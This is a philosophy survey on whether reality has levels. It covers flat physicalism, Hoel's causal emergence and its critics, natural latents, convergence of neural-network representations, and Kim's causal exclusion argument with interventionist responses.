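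But functionalists can accept that the sequences share a physical aspect without conceding much. Suppose one adding machine uses gears and another uses transistors. Someone who knew the laws of physics and the position of every particle could work out that both machines add, so neither contains anything non-physical. Yet addition appears in no law of physics. Fodor counted a category as a physical kind only if it appeared in those laws, which makes the machines physically heterogeneous. They are not heterogeneous if any relevant aspect counts as a physical kind, as Hemmo and Shenker hold.

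The argument for dualism needs the human and the octopus to be heterogeneous in Hemmo and Shenker's sense, but functionalists usually claim only that they are heterogeneous in Fodor's, so the argument fails against most of them. It does work against anyone who says that the two have nothing relevant in common, not even a pattern of causes and effects. Hemmo and Shenker read Fodor this way because he called the existence of regularities above physics a mystery, but someone can be unable to explain those regularities without believing in non-physical facts.

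They could still object that this kind of functionalism shouldn't be called non-reductive. Some functionalists agree. *The emergence of spacetime* (2024) discusses spacetime functionalism, the view that spacetime is whatever plays a certain role in a deeper physical theory. It restates Hemmo and Shenker's dilemma and answers that this view was never meant to be non-reductive.

### Gliders and unwatched patterns

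The gliders in Conway's Game of Life look like a counterexample to the view that only one level exists, because they follow a rule of their own. After four steps, when a glider has moved one square, only one of its five "on" cells was on at the start. After eight steps, none of them was, but the glider is still there.

In Conway's Game of Life, the rule for cells explains how gliders behave. An "on" cell stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and an "off" cell turns on if exactly three are. Applying this rule four times to a glider produces the same shape one square further along. The rule for cells still holds when a glider runs into something, even though the glider stops moving in this regular way. To be a counterexample to Yudkowsky's claim that only the physical level exists, the game would need a further instruction in its program, such as one that switched a cell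 off because it belonged to a glider.

Gliders in Conway's Game of Life are harder to reconcile with the idea that everything above the lowest level is only in the map. If the game ran on a computer with nobody watching, the shape would still travel across the grid. Yudkowsky can accept this, since he writes that there are patterns in reality where we see hands, and that these patterns have something in common but are not fundamental. The label and the decision to keep track of the pattern belong only to the map.

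He also writes that "the scale of a map is not a fact about the territory". That is true, but whether a small-scale map is good enough for a journey depends partly on the territory. In the system with four microstates, for example, someone chose to build an instrument that distinguishes odd from even, but its readings alternate because of how the system behaves. A statement of the view that mentions only our convenience leaves out the system's contribution to making a simplified model work.

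### Whether there is a bottom level

If only one level exists, it is presumably the lowest, but there may not be a lowest level. In *Is There a Fundamental Level?*, Schaffer (2003) argues that there is no good evidence either way. To show that matter has smallest parts, one would need evidence that physicists will complete their theory, that the completed theory will be about particles, and that those particles will have no parts. Schaffer finds no evidence for any of the three.

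Predictions that physics is nearly complete have a poor record. Albert Michelson thought in 1894 that most of the great underlying principles were probably already in place, and Max Born said in 1928 that physics would be over in six months. Physicists have gone from atoms to electrons, protons and neutrons, and then to quarks, and some suspect that quarks have parts too. Even a complete theory of particles might not describe the smallest things. Blaise Pascal imagined that every bit of matter contains a miniature universe, whose matter contains still smaller universes, and so on forever. If the same laws held at every size, physicists could know all of them even if there were no smallest level.

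Schaffer thinks physicalism would fail if there were no lowest level. If a physicalist said that everything depends on some finite number of levels, that would leave out the things below them. If the physicalist said instead that everything depends on the subatomic level and whatever is below it, that would be true. But it would be equally true of the psychological level and whatever is below it, and nothing would make one cut-off better than the other. Schaffer concludes that in such a world minds and mountains would be just as real as mesons.

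Hemmo and Shenker have a partial defence, because their view requires a complete state, not smallest things. Schaffer allows that the division into ever smaller parts might be "boring" below some depth, as in Pascal's picture, so that facts about the larger things settle everything about their parts. A complete microstate would then exist even if every particle had parts. But if there were something new at every depth, no description would be complete, and flat physicalism as they state it would fail. Yudkowsky would have to give up the idea that the territory has a single level, but he could still say at every depth that a wing is nothing over and above what lies below it. The evidence supports this more modest claim better than the claim that there is one level.

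### Whether fundamental physics is about small things

People who speak of the physical level often picture tiny parts. Yudkowsky, for example, describes hands as made of fingers, fingers as made of muscle and bone, and so on down to elementary fields. But a field extends through space and is not obviously a small part of anything. Schaffer quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg warning that it is foolhardy to assume we know even the terms in which physicists will formulate a final theory.

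In Hemmo and Shenker's flat physicalism, the microstate of the universe is a state of the whole universe, so a microstate is neither small nor part of something larger. In quantum mechanics, the separate states of two entangled particles don't determine their joint state, so describing the parts one at a time may leave something out. If so, the fundamental level might be that of the largest thing there is. Flat physicalism can accommodate this possibility quite well, but it would be a much bigger problem for Oppenheim and Putnam's ladder of levels.

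Quantum mechanics may raise a different problem for Hemmo and Shenker. *Einstein Was Not a Flat Physicalist* (2025) accepts physicalism but argues that their version depends on classical physics. It holds that macroscopic kinds in quantum statistical mechanics are groups of states that are equivalent relative to a set of measurable quantities, rather than functions of microstates. Hemmo and Shenker could respond that the average value of a quantity is still a function of the quantum state once the quantity is chosen. They already think that the choice of aspects depends on what observers and instruments respond to. The objection would be stronger if the choice of quantities depended on facts that the quantum state and the physical laws leave open.

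Other critics, including George Ellis and Barbara Drossel, argue that physics itself refutes reductionism. Halvorson (2025), in *Fundamental Physics and Middle-Sized Dry Goods*, doubts that these arguments work and thinks the debate is unclear.

### How far the dispute is about the word "real"

The philosopher Karen Bennett, quoted by Hemmo and Shenker, admits that she has no real argument against the claim that the world is flat, but calls it "crazypants". She has in mind someone who denies that people exist, which neither Yudkowsky nor Hemmo and Shenker do. When Yudkowsky says that higher levels are not "out there", he means that the laws of physics don't list things like wings separately. When Dennett calls a pattern real, he means that it allows a shorter description than a complete list of the details. A wing can therefore be real in Dennett's sense even if the laws of physics don't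 list it separately.

Much of the disagreement with List is also about how to use the word "level". Hemmo and Shenker say there would be levels of reality only if some higher-level facts were not part of the lower-level ones. List says there are levels because lower-level facts determine higher-level facts of a different kind. But both theories use functions from detailed states to less detailed ones, since List's supervenience assigns one higher-level world to each lower-level world, and an aspect, in Hemmo and Shenker's sense, assigns one value to each microstate. A flat physicalist could even accept Wimsatt's peaks by reading them as the claim that regular aspects are unusually common at certain sizes.

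One real difference between Ladyman and Ross's view and Hemmo and Shenker's is the special status of physics. For Ladyman and Ross, quarks and cats both exist because they are patterns that support predictions. Their view could still hold if physicists kept finding deeper structure, whereas Hemmo and Shenker's requires some physical description to be complete.

Hemmo and Shenker also think the difference matters for research, because they say belief in multiple realisability holds science back by implying there is no point in looking for what apparently different cases have in common physically. They would have a practical disagreement with functionalists if they expected biologists to find a specific similarity between the nerves of humans and octopuses in pain. But a shared pattern of causes and effects could also count as a physical aspect by their definition. Unless they say more about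 which aspects are relevant, their theory predicts nothing about octopus nerves that a functionalist would have to deny.

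## Whether the right level can be read off a system or must be chosen

List's theory allows endlessly many partitions, and Hemmo and Shenker's allows endlessly many aspects, but neither has a test that separates the useful ones from the rest. A numerical measure might provide one. If one grouping of a system's states scored best regardless of what anyone wanted to know, that would be good evidence for realism about levels. If the best grouping changes with the measure or the question, conventionalists have the better case. A middle possibility is that people have to choose the question, but the system then determines the answer.

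### Effective information

The best-known measure comes from the theory of causal emergence, which the neuroscientist Erik Hoel introduced with Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi in 2013. In *When the map is better than the territory* (2016), Hoel argues that a model that leaves out detail can capture a system's causes and effects better than a complete model.

To find a system's effective information, start it in each of its n possible states equally often and record which state comes next. Effective information is the average amount by which learning the starting state reduces uncertainty about the next one:

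EI = H(E) − H(E|C)

Here C is the starting state (the cause), E is the next state (the effect), and H is uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit. Hoel uses equal weights so that the result depends on what each state would lead to, not on how often the system is in it.

Suppose a system has four states. From state 1, 2 or 3 it moves at random to one of those three, possibly the same one again. State 4 always leads to itself. With equal weights on the starting states, all four next states are equally likely, so H(E) is 2 bits. The next state is certain if the system started in state 4, but any other start leaves log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, of uncertainty. The average uncertainty is ¾ × 1.58 ≈ 1.19 bits, so the effective information is 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits.

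We can group states 1, 2 and 3 as "A" and call state 4 "B". A always leads to A, and B always leads to B. If A and B are equally likely starting states, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about the next state, and knowing the starting state removes all of it. The two-state description therefore scores 1 bit, which is more than the four-state description scores. Hoel calls this kind of gain causal emergence.

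Hoel explains it by splitting effective information into two factors, log₂ n, where n is the number of states, and "effectiveness", which is 1 when each state leads reliably to its own next state. The detailed description scores 2 × 0.41 and the coarse one 1 × 1, so coarse-graining halves the first factor but more than doubles the second. Hoel compares this to sending messages over a noisy line. Sending a 12-bit message with the four detailed states would take only six steps but would probably introduce many errors. With A and B, the message would take twelve steps and arrive intact.

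### Where the extra information comes from

The two scores use different weights. Equal weights on the four detailed states give A a weight of ¾, because A contains three of them. But Hoel gives A a weight of ½ when scoring the two-state description. The table shows what happens when the weights match.

| Weights on states 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Weights on A and B | Detailed score | Two-state score |
|---|---|---|---|
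| ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ | ¾, ¼ | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |
| ⅙, ⅙, ⅙, ½ | ½, ½ | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Hoel's comparison takes the detailed score from the top row and the two-state score from the bottom row, but there is no gain within either row.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson made this objection in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn't)* (2017), using a system with eight states. Seven lead to state 1, and the eighth leads to itself. The detailed description scores about 0.54 bits, and the obvious two-state description scores 1 bit. Aaronson calls the difference "a normalization issue". If the weights on the groups have to come from the weights on the detailed states, a coarse description can never score higher than the detailed one, because the detailed state determines the group.

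Hoel doesn't dispute the arithmetic. He had written that the choice of a model "warps" the distribution of interventions, which he regards as how coarse-graining works. In The Intrinsic Perspective's *a primer on causal emergence*, he replied that Aaronson had misunderstood the theory. Jansma and Hoel (2025), in *Engineering Emergence*, give the fullest defence of equal weights at every scale. To find out what a light switch does, people compare "up" with "down" without counting how many arrangements of atoms correspond to each. Jansma and Hoel liken equal weighting to running a separate randomised trial at each scale.

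The example is a good reason to treat "up" and "down" alike when testing a switch, but it doesn't show that the switch has more causal power than its atoms. The effect a trial estimates doesn't depend on how many patients are in each group. Similarly, a switch that reliably controls a bulb does so whether someone puts it up half the time or three quarters of the time. But the mutual information is 1 bit in the first case and 0.81 bits in the second, so the score depends partly on how often the experimenter chooses each position.

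Hoel's own comparison with communication clarifies the difficulty. Claude Shannon defined a channel's capacity as the highest mutual information that any weighting of its inputs can achieve, so nobody has to choose the weights. Both descriptions of the four-state system have a capacity of 1 bit. The coarse one reaches it with equal weights, and the detailed one with the weights in the bottom row of the table. A coarse description can never have a higher capacity than the detailed one, since every weighting of the groups corresponds to some weighting of the states inside them. The coarse description therefore loses its advantage when the measure no longer depends on an arbitrary choice of weights.

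Eberhardt and Lee (2022), in *Causal Emergence*, object to another kind of averaging. Hoel defines setting the system to A as the average of setting it to state 1, 2 or 3. This is harmless here because all three states have the same future, but his measure can also group states that behave differently. One of their examples is total cholesterol, which combines LDL cholesterol, a cause of heart disease, with HDL cholesterol, which on the usual simplified account protects against it. Two diets might lower total cholesterol by the same amount but have opposite effects, depending on which kind they lowered. Averaging their effects still gives a number, but it may describe neither diet.

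One of the paper's referees, whose reports the journal published, was less troubled by this example. The referee argued that if the two kinds of cholesterol cancel out, grouping them should give a low score, so Hoel's method would not choose that grouping. But the referee agreed that the equal weights were arbitrary, and thought they restricted the theory to questions about how a mechanism would respond, rather than what a system actually does.

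*Causal Emergence* also shows that the result can depend on whether we group a system's states before or after following them through time. Suppose state a leads to b, b leads to c, and c leads to itself, and we group a and b together. If we average over a and b first, the system has a ½ chance of still being in the group after one step, and so a ¼ chance after two. But if we follow the detailed states for two steps before grouping them, both a and b have reached c, so the chance is zero. A description that gives different answers depending on when we average is a poor candidate for a level of reality.

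Dewhurst (2020), in *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns*, accepts that effective information measures something useful but denies that it reveals new causes. Nobody can put the system into group A without putting it into state 1, 2 or 3, so every intervention on the group is also an intervention on the individual states. When effective information rises, "nothing has changed other than our way of describing the system". Dewhurst suggests that Hoel has found a way to identify real patterns in Dennett's sense. That would still give realists some support, but they would need a measure of a description's efficiency that doesn't depend on the choice of weights.

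*Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* (2026) continues the practice Aaronson criticised. It applies equal weights directly to the coarse states, then spreads each one's weight evenly over the detailed states inside it.

### Hoel's revised theory

Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, agrees that a theory of emergence shouldn't depend on equal weights. The new version still recommends them but claims to find gains without them. It drops the size factor and scores a description by adding two quantities and subtracting 1. One is determinism, which is high when each cause has a predictable effect. The other is specificity, which is high when different causes have different effects. In their information-theoretic form, these are

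determinism = 1 − H(E|C) / log₂ n

specificity = H(E) / log₂ n

so the total is

[H(E) − H(E|C)] / log₂ n

This fraction is the same mutual information as before, divided by the most information that a description with n states could carry.

In the four-state system, the weights ⅙, ⅙, ⅙ and ½ give the detailed description 1 bit out of a possible 2, a score of 0.5. The two-state description with matching weights gets 1 bit out of a possible 1, a score of 1. With the other pair of matching weights, the scores are 0.41 and 0.81. The coarse description scores higher both times, so Hoel is right that the gain persists when the weights change. It persists because the possible maximum falls from 2 bits to 1. The two descriptions predict equally well, and the detailed one scores lower because it draws distinctions that make no difference to what happens next.

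This is an objective fact about the system, and it's a reason to prefer the coarse description when we want a simple model. But Hoel also holds that a coarse scale adds causal power beyond that of the detailed scale, and one of his own examples makes this hard to believe. In it, eight states fall into two groups of four, and each state moves at random within its group. With equal weights, the old measure gives 1 bit to both the eight-state and the two-state description, so it finds no causal emergence. The new measure gives ⅓ to the eight-state description and 1 to the two-state description. Hoel presents this as a case of causal emergence that the old theory missed.

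The same table of probabilities, however, also describes a light switch that nobody touches, next to two coins that someone tosses at every step. The switch has two positions and the coins can land in four ways, which makes eight states. A description of the switch and coins together scores ⅓, while a description of the switch alone scores 1. Adding a third coin would lower the first score to ¼. The switch alone scores higher because that description leaves out the irrelevant coins, not because the switch has gained any power over what happens next.

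So the revised theory avoids the objection that its gains come only from mismatched weights, but those gains now come from a choice about how to normalise. That choice is easier to defend because wasted detail is a real defect in a description, though wasted detail isn't evidence of additional causes.

In the revision, Hoel also gives up the search for a single best level. He treats each description as a slice of a larger object and asks how much each one adds. Jansma and Hoel extend this to every possible grouping of a system's states. Eight states can be grouped in 4,140 ways. They compare each grouping's score with the best score among the finer groupings below it, and keep the groupings that improve on it. In a five-state example, only five of the 52 groupings remain, and the one that adds most is also the intuitive one, which separates the states into sources, a cycle and sinks.

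Groupings with the same number of groups can score very differently. One six-state system scores 0.63 in full detail. With its states paired into three groups, it scores 0.84 under one pairing and 0.13 under another. Once the measure is fixed, the system determines which pairing scores higher, as a realist would expect.

But the method also keeps groupings that few people would call levels. In the four-state system, states 1, 2 and 3 behave identically, so it is arbitrary to group states 1 and 2 and leave state 3 separate. Yet by Jansma and Hoel's formulas, this intermediate grouping raises the score from 0.41 to about 0.58, so it counts as making its own causal contribution. The same is true of the two groupings that leave state 1 or state 2 separate instead.

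Hoel's 2025 paper discards groupings whose simplified dynamics don't match the detailed ones, which would rule out the group of a and b in the earlier example. Jansma and Hoel drop this check and report that it made no significant difference to their results. Their largest systems have 40 states, and they assume that the detailed states and every transition probability are already known. Anyone applying the method to a brain would first have to decide what the detailed states are.

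That decision matters because the gains disappear if every detailed state leads to exactly one next state and no two lead to the same one. Classical physics describes closed systems this way. Hoel accepts the point but replies that few scientific models are like this, and that a model of the entire universe would leave nobody outside to intervene on it. He may be right about scientific practice, but a flat physicalist can answer that the higher level's extra causal power then comes from what the lower-level model left out.

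### Grouping states by their futures

States 1, 2 and 3 of the four-state system can be grouped without any weights, because they give exactly the same probabilities for what happens next. James Crutchfield's computational mechanics, which is older than Hoel's approach, uses a similar rule. It groups histories of a process that lead to the same predictions about its whole future. Nobody has to decide how often each state should occur, so this kind of rule is a better model for a realist than effective information.

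It doesn't remove every choice. In a natural system, few pairs of states have exactly the same future, so someone has to choose what to predict and how much difference to tolerate. If we want to predict the coins' next landing as well as the switch, states with the same switch position still belong together, because each toss is independent of the last. But if the coins stay on the table, their present positions predict their future ones, so we can ignore those positions only if we don't need to predict the coins. Rizi makes the choice explicit by treating coarse-graining as lossy compression. The best compression depends on which errors count and how large they may be, but once that standard is set, which compression is best is a matter of fact.

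Sticker (2026), in *The Architecture of Inter-Level Representation*, argues that the laws of the detailed level never determine which higher-level description to use. Chemists have four ways of analysing chemical bonds that can give incompatible results for the same quantum state, and the Schrödinger equation doesn't determine which to use. Sticker thinks the same is true of temperature, since people decide to count two gases as the same if their temperatures agree. But that decision has consequences nobody chooses. If someone decides to record only the sum of two dice, there are six ways to get a seven and one way to get a two, whatever their reasons for recording the sum.

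### Emergence relative to a choice

Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining*, build the choices into the definition of emergence. They use category theory, a branch of mathematics about objects and the arrows between them. A description of a system is a category, and a coarse-graining is a functor, which is a map from one category to another that preserves the way arrows combine. For a coarse-graining Q and a property P, they require three things:

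Emergence_P(Q) ⇔ Adm(Q) and Nontrivial(Q) and Lift_P(Q)

Q must be of a kind the investigator allows, do more than rename things, and improve P. P could be effective information, but it could also be something unrelated to causes.

One of Liu and Zhang's examples starts with irregular 81-cornered polygons. They average each run of nine neighbouring corners to produce a nine-cornered polygon, and measure how far each shape is from perfect rotational symmetry and from a second kind of symmetry that includes reflections. For one polygon, averaging reduces the first distance from 1.65 to 0.83 and the second from 0.55 to 0.08, so symmetry emerges. For another, the second distance falls from 0.53 to 0.04 but the first rises from 7.16 to 7.84. Whether symmetry emerges in that case depends on whether the investigator requires both kinds or only the second.

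They conclude that emergence depends on the observer only in a limited sense. Once someone has fixed the coarse-graining, the property and the rules about what is allowed, the answer is a mathematical fact that anyone can check. Looking for the coarse-graining that improves the property most makes the choice less arbitrary, but several may do equally well, and a different property may favour a different one.

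This states the middle position clearly but gives little evidence for it. The definition includes Q and P, so it would make emergence relative to them even if every sensible property favoured the same coarse-graining. The evidence has to come from measures that give conflicting results, as Hoel's two measures do for the switch and the coins. Liu and Zhang warn that, under their approach, a claim of emergence may only mean that "a preferred description scores better by a preferred measure". They also acknowledge that their examples compare numbers without fully constructing the categories and functors that the definition requires.

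### Natural latents

Instead of scoring levels, one could ask whether independent observers arrive at the same ones. John Wentworth and David Lorell, who study how abstractions form, have worked out conditions under which they must. They consider a system with parts X₁, …, Xₙ and a hidden variable Λ that summarises something about them. Λ is a natural latent if it has two properties. First, the parts are independent of one another once Λ is known:

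P(X₁, …, Xₙ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × … × P(Xₙ | Λ)

Second, Λ can be worked out from any one of the parts. This resembles Wimsatt's demand that real things be detectable in several independent ways.

If a coin's bias is unknown, its tosses are not independent, since a long run of heads makes another head more likely. For someone who knows the bias, earlier tosses don't help predict later ones, so the bias has the first property. A single toss reveals very little about the bias, but if each part is a batch of 1,000 tosses, the proportion of heads in a batch will typically be within about 1.6 percentage points of the bias. Any batch then gives a fairly good estimate of the bias, so the bias is approximately a natural latent.

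Other summaries of the coin fail one condition or the other. Knowing the bias and how the first toss landed makes the batches independent, but nobody can recover the first toss from the later batches. Whether the coin favours heads is usually easy to recover from any batch, but knowing it doesn't make the batches independent, because a batch with 90% heads still suggests that the next will have more than 60%.

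Wentworth and Lorell's theorem concerns two observers who make the same predictions about the parts but may explain them with different hidden variables. The exact version has a short proof. Suppose one observer's variable Λ can be worked out from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, and the other observer's variable M makes X₁ and X₂ independent. Given M, the value of Λ worked out from X₁ must be independent of the value worked out from X₂. But these are the same value, and a value can be independent of itself only if it is certain, so M determines Λ. If both variables are natural latents, each determines the other, and the observers differ only in notation, as when one records the chance of heads and the other records the odds. Wentworth and Lorell also show that the conclusion holds approximately if the conditions do.

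This is better evidence for realism than a high score, because it explains why people with different interests might need the same variable. But it requires observers to agree already about what to expect and to divide the system into the same parts. The division matters because the bias can be recovered from batches of 1,000 tosses but not from single tosses, although batches of 2,000 would lead to the same variable. The choice of weights also returns in another form. Someone already certain that a coin lands heads 60% of the time treats the tosses as independent from the start and has no bias left to discover. The bias is a useful variable only for someone who considers a range of possible coins.

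Many systems have no natural latent. Suppose two lamps are each on half the time and match nine times in ten. The only variable that can be worked out with certainty from either lamp alone is a constant, and knowing a constant doesn't make the lamps independent. The theorem doesn't establish which variables observers would use for such a system, or that real observers look for natural latents where they exist.

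### Whether separately trained networks agree

Artificial neural networks allow a more direct test, since researchers can train many of them separately and compare them. A network represents each input as a long list of numbers. Two networks may use different numbers for the same input, so researchers often compare which inputs have similar lists in each network.

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that networks are converging on a shared model of reality. Among 78 vision networks, those that did well on a wide range of tasks resembled one another more than the weaker ones did. They also compared vision networks with language networks, using about a thousand pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, they counted how many of its ten nearest neighbours in the vision network were also among the caption's ten nearest neighbours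 in the language network. Better language models agreed more with the vision networks. The highest overlap was about 16%, well above the roughly 1% expected by chance, but most of the neighbours still differed.

Agreement between text networks can be much closer. In 2025, Rishi Jha and colleagues trained a program to translate one network's representations of text into another's, without showing it any passage encoded by both. For some pairs of networks, the translations had a cosine similarity of up to 0.92 with the true representations, where 1 means they point in the same direction. This would hardly be possible unless the two networks arranged passages in similar ways.

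Shared data could explain much of this. Networks trained on text learn from overlapping collections of human writing, which already sort the world into human categories. Any two networks that learn English will probably represent the days of the week similarly, even though the seven-day week is a convention. The agreement between vision and language networks is harder to explain this way, because some of the vision networks learned without any text. Even so, they learned from photographs whose subjects people had chosen.

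Wentworth and Lorell's theorem can't separate these explanations, because it assumes that observers agree about the data. Under the theorem, two observers of human writing would converge on the writers' conventions as readily as two observers of coins would converge on the bias. A stronger test would be to train networks on measurements from different instruments, with no human labels and little human selection, and check whether they group cells, tissues and organisms in the same way.

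## Whether mental states can cause anything if brain states suffice

Dewhurst denied that Hoel had found new causes by grouping a system's states, and Kim had raised a similar doubt about minds. Suppose someone wants a drink of water and reaches for a glass. A neuroscientist could in principle trace the movement back through muscles and nerves to a state of the brain, N. The philosopher Eric Marcus discusses a similar case, a hand's rising, and remarks that it is hard to see what the intention contributes, since the physiological process seems sufficient without it.

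### The exclusion argument

Kim turned this impression into an argument:

1. The wish for water is distinct from N, although anyone in state N must have the wish (distinctness).
2. Every physical event has a sufficient physical cause, and in the case of the arm's movement that cause is N (completeness).
3. If an event has a sufficient cause, nothing distinct from that cause also causes it, unless two causes happen to coincide (exclusion).
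4. Deliberate movements are not regular coincidences of this kind.
5. So the wish does not cause the arm to move.

Two assassins shooting the same victim at the same moment is an example of a coincidence. It would be very odd if every deliberate movement had two separate causes in this way. The exclusion premise also needs an exception for chains of causes. N causes a nerve signal, which causes the movement, so N and the signal can both be causes of the movement. This exception doesn't cover the wish, because the wish is present at the same time as N and isn't a later link in the chain.

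Limiting wishes to mental effects does not avoid the problem. If a wish brings back a memory of a mountain stream, the memory also has a neural base, and Kim argued that the wish could produce the memory only by producing that base. Any mental cause would then have to act on the brain.

Karen Bennett has questioned the comparison with assassins. Either assassin could have fired without the other, and the victim would still have died. But N can't occur without the wish, so we can't ask what N would have done alone. This weakens the case for the exclusion premise, though it doesn't yet explain how the wish can be a cause.

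The main ways out each give up one premise.

| View | Premise it gives up | What it implies about the wish |
|---|---|---|
| Emergentism, if it gives wholes new powers | completeness | it adds a cause that physics leaves out |
| Flat physicalism and Kim's local reductions | distinctness | it is itself something physical |
| Fodor's and List's views | exclusion | it can be a cause although N is sufficient |
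| Epiphenomenalism | none | it causes nothing |

Other views about levels leave more choice about which premise to reject. If every reduction in Oppenheim and Putnam's hierarchy were completed, it would be tempting to give up distinctness. Dennett's real patterns fit better with giving up exclusion, since a glider and its cells don't seem to compete as causes. But someone could accept Wimsatt's peaks, or share Potochnik's doubts about levels, and still reject any one of the premises.

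Kim thought the wish and N were on the same level. In *Mind in a Physical World* (1998), he distinguished levels, which rank wholes above their parts, from orders, which rank the properties of a single thing. If functionalists are right, wanting water is the second-order property of being in some state that typically results from a lack of water and leads to drinking. N is the first-order property that fills this role. Both belong to the same person, so they compete to explain the same movement. By contrast, a ten-kilogram table can do things that none of its parts can do alone, so its mass doesn't compete with theirs.

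This was Kim's answer to the objection that the argument proves too much. If neurons leave no causal role for wishes, molecules might seem to leave none for neurons either. But second-order properties are common outside psychology. Being a poison, for example, is having some chemical property or other that does harm. In Robertson and Wilson's collection, Brad Weslake sides with critics who think the exclusion problem spreads to every science above the most complete one. Ned Block warned that if there is no lowest level, causal powers would drain away altogether. Few people would accept that poisons never harm anyone, so the more sciences the argument applies to, the more suspicious its premises look.

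### A tennis player's glucose

People often describe a mental state's effect on the brain as downward causation, because they think of the mind as a higher level that acts on the neurons below. Craver and Bechtel (2007), in *Top-down causation without top-down causes*, argue that such cases combine causation within a level with constitution between levels. Constitution is the relation between a mechanism's activity and the activities that make it up.

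Their main example is Hal, who starts to play tennis. Soon his muscle cells are taking up glucose from his blood and breaking it down. It is natural to say that playing tennis, an activity of the whole man, caused this change in his cells.

The detailed story begins with nerve signals to Hal's muscles. The signals make the muscles use up ATP, the molecule that powers contraction, leaving more of a related molecule, ADP. The extra ADP can accept phosphate at the end of the series of reactions that breaks down glucose. That lets the earlier reactions proceed, and the cell starts breaking down new glucose molecules. All these steps are ordinary causes and effects. Tennis isn't an additional cause, because the signals to the muscles are part of Hal's playing.

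Craver and Bechtel give several reasons for not calling this second relation causal. Causes and effects should be distinct, but a whole overlaps its parts. Causation also usually runs one way. The height of the sun affects the length of a shadow, but not the reverse. In a mechanism, however, any change in the overall activity is a change in some of the parts, and a change in the working parts is a change in the mechanism. They imagine an assassin who charges for stopping a general's vital functions and then charges extra for the general's death, which bills the client twice for one thing.

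They accept causation between things of different sizes. A virus can cause a general's death in the ordinary sense, because the virus isn't part of the general.

Craver and Bechtel's analysis relies on a contrast between causes within a level and causes between levels, but Eronen found that their account gives no way to tell when two things are on the same level. Eronen would keep the distinction between cause and constitution and drop the levels. A retina as a whole doesn't cause one of its own rods to fire, because the rod is part of the retina, but there is nothing puzzling about an elephant squashing a fly, which isn't part of the elephant. This preserves most of what is helpful in the tennis example.

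But neither version answers Kim, who asked whether the wish causes the arm to move. Craver and Bechtel say that they assume higher-level causes exist and don't argue for them. If N constitutes the wish, their analysis explains why the wish doesn't cause N, but Kim never said it did. Eronen points out that Kim's question remains even without levels, because it only requires two candidate causes for one effect.

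### Voltages and channels

The philosopher James Woodward, in *Downward Causation and Levels*, agrees that wholes don't act on their parts but thinks there is still plenty of downward causation. On Woodward's interventionist theory, only variables can be causes and effects. A variable is anything that can take different values, such as a voltage or the amount of a hormone. X causes Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y in a regular way. An intervention is a change to X that affects Y, if at all, only through X. Random assignment in a drug trial is meant to produce this kind of change.

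Woodward's main example is the membrane of a neuron, where the voltage and the conductance of the ion channels (how easily ions pass through them) affect each other, as in the heart cells that Noble modelled. Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley isolated the voltage's effect on the channels with a voltage clamp, a device that holds the voltage at a chosen value whatever the channels do. When they changed that value, the channels responded as their model predicted.

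A channel's conductance isn't part of the membrane's voltage, even though the channel is part of the membrane and the voltage's effect on it looks like a whole acting on a part. Woodward's test is whether each variable could be set to any of its values regardless of the other's value. "Saying hello" and "saying hello loudly" fail because nobody can do the second without doing the first. Voltage and conductance pass, and the voltage clamp is good evidence that they do.

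At a much larger scale, a monkey's social rank and its brain chemistry can affect each other. Moving a monkey to a troop of weaker rivals can raise its rank, which can in turn raise its level of serotonin, a chemical that carries signals between neurons. Giving a monkey a drug that raises its serotonin can also raise its rank. Experiments can test both directions of influence, so neither is mysterious.

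Woodward adds that a higher-level variable counts as a cause only if its effect is the same, or nearly so, however the lower level realises it. If every neural state that realises the wish for water leads the person to reach for it, the differences between those states don't affect whether the person reaches. They may still affect the exact path of the hand. Woodward accepts this, since which details matter always depends on the effect in question.

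By this standard, the wish seems to be a cause, because someone who had already had enough to drink wouldn't want the water and wouldn't reach for it. But while an experimenter can clamp the voltage and alter the channels separately, nobody can remove the wish and leave N as it was.

### What to hold fixed

Michael Baumgartner, in *Interventionism and Epiphenomenalism*, uses this difference to construct an exclusion argument out of Woodward's own definitions from 2003. Applied to the glass of water, it runs as follows:

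1. The wish causes the movement only if some possible intervention changes the wish independently of every cause of the movement that doesn't work through the wish.
2. N causes the movement, and it doesn't work through the wish, because supervenience is not a causal relation.
3. The wish can't change unless N changes.
4. So no such intervention is possible, and the wish doesn't cause the movement.

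This argument needs only the premise that N is one cause of the movement, not completeness or a ban on double causes. The same reasoning would imply that the temperature of a gas can't cause anything that the motion of its molecules causes. Baumgartner rejects the argument's conclusion and takes its falsity as a reason to revise either Woodward's definitions or the idea that mental properties supervene on physical ones without reducing to them.

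Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober had already argued that holding the neural base N fixed is a mistake. A good experiment controls for common causes of the wish and the movement, such as a loud noise that makes someone both thirsty and restless, but N isn't a common cause. To measure what the wish adds to N, we would have to compare cases of N with the wish to cases of N without it, and the second kind is impossible. Woodward (2011), in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, likewise says that exclusion arguments rest on mistaken assumptions about what to hold fixed. This agrees with ordinary scientific practice, since scientists testing whether heating a gas raises its pressure don't try to keep every molecule moving as before.

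This answer is harder to build into the theory. In 2008 Woodward suggested that a causal claim has no clear sense if testing it would require an impossible intervention. Baumgartner, in *The Logical Form of Interventionism*, points out that this is a substantial change from the 2003 definitions, which make "the wish moves the arm" false. The 2008 version makes the claim meaningless, or at best leaves its truth undecided. Neither version supports the view that wishes move arms.

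Weslake proposes a better repair. Interventionists represent causes in models, and a standard rule lets a model contain only variables that someone could in principle set independently. The wish and N therefore can't appear in the same model. Weslake redefines an intervention so that it must be independent only of rival causes that can appear in a model with the variable being tested. An intervention on the wish then doesn't have to be independent of N, so the wish can be a cause of the movement.

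The repair doesn't rescue every view of the mind, which suggests that it doesn't simply define the problem away. A dualist who thinks that the wish could vary while N stayed the same has to allow a model that contains both. If N is sufficient for the movement, changing the wish alone in that model would make no difference to the arm. So the dualist still has an exclusion problem, and the physicalist avoids it only because N guarantees the wish.

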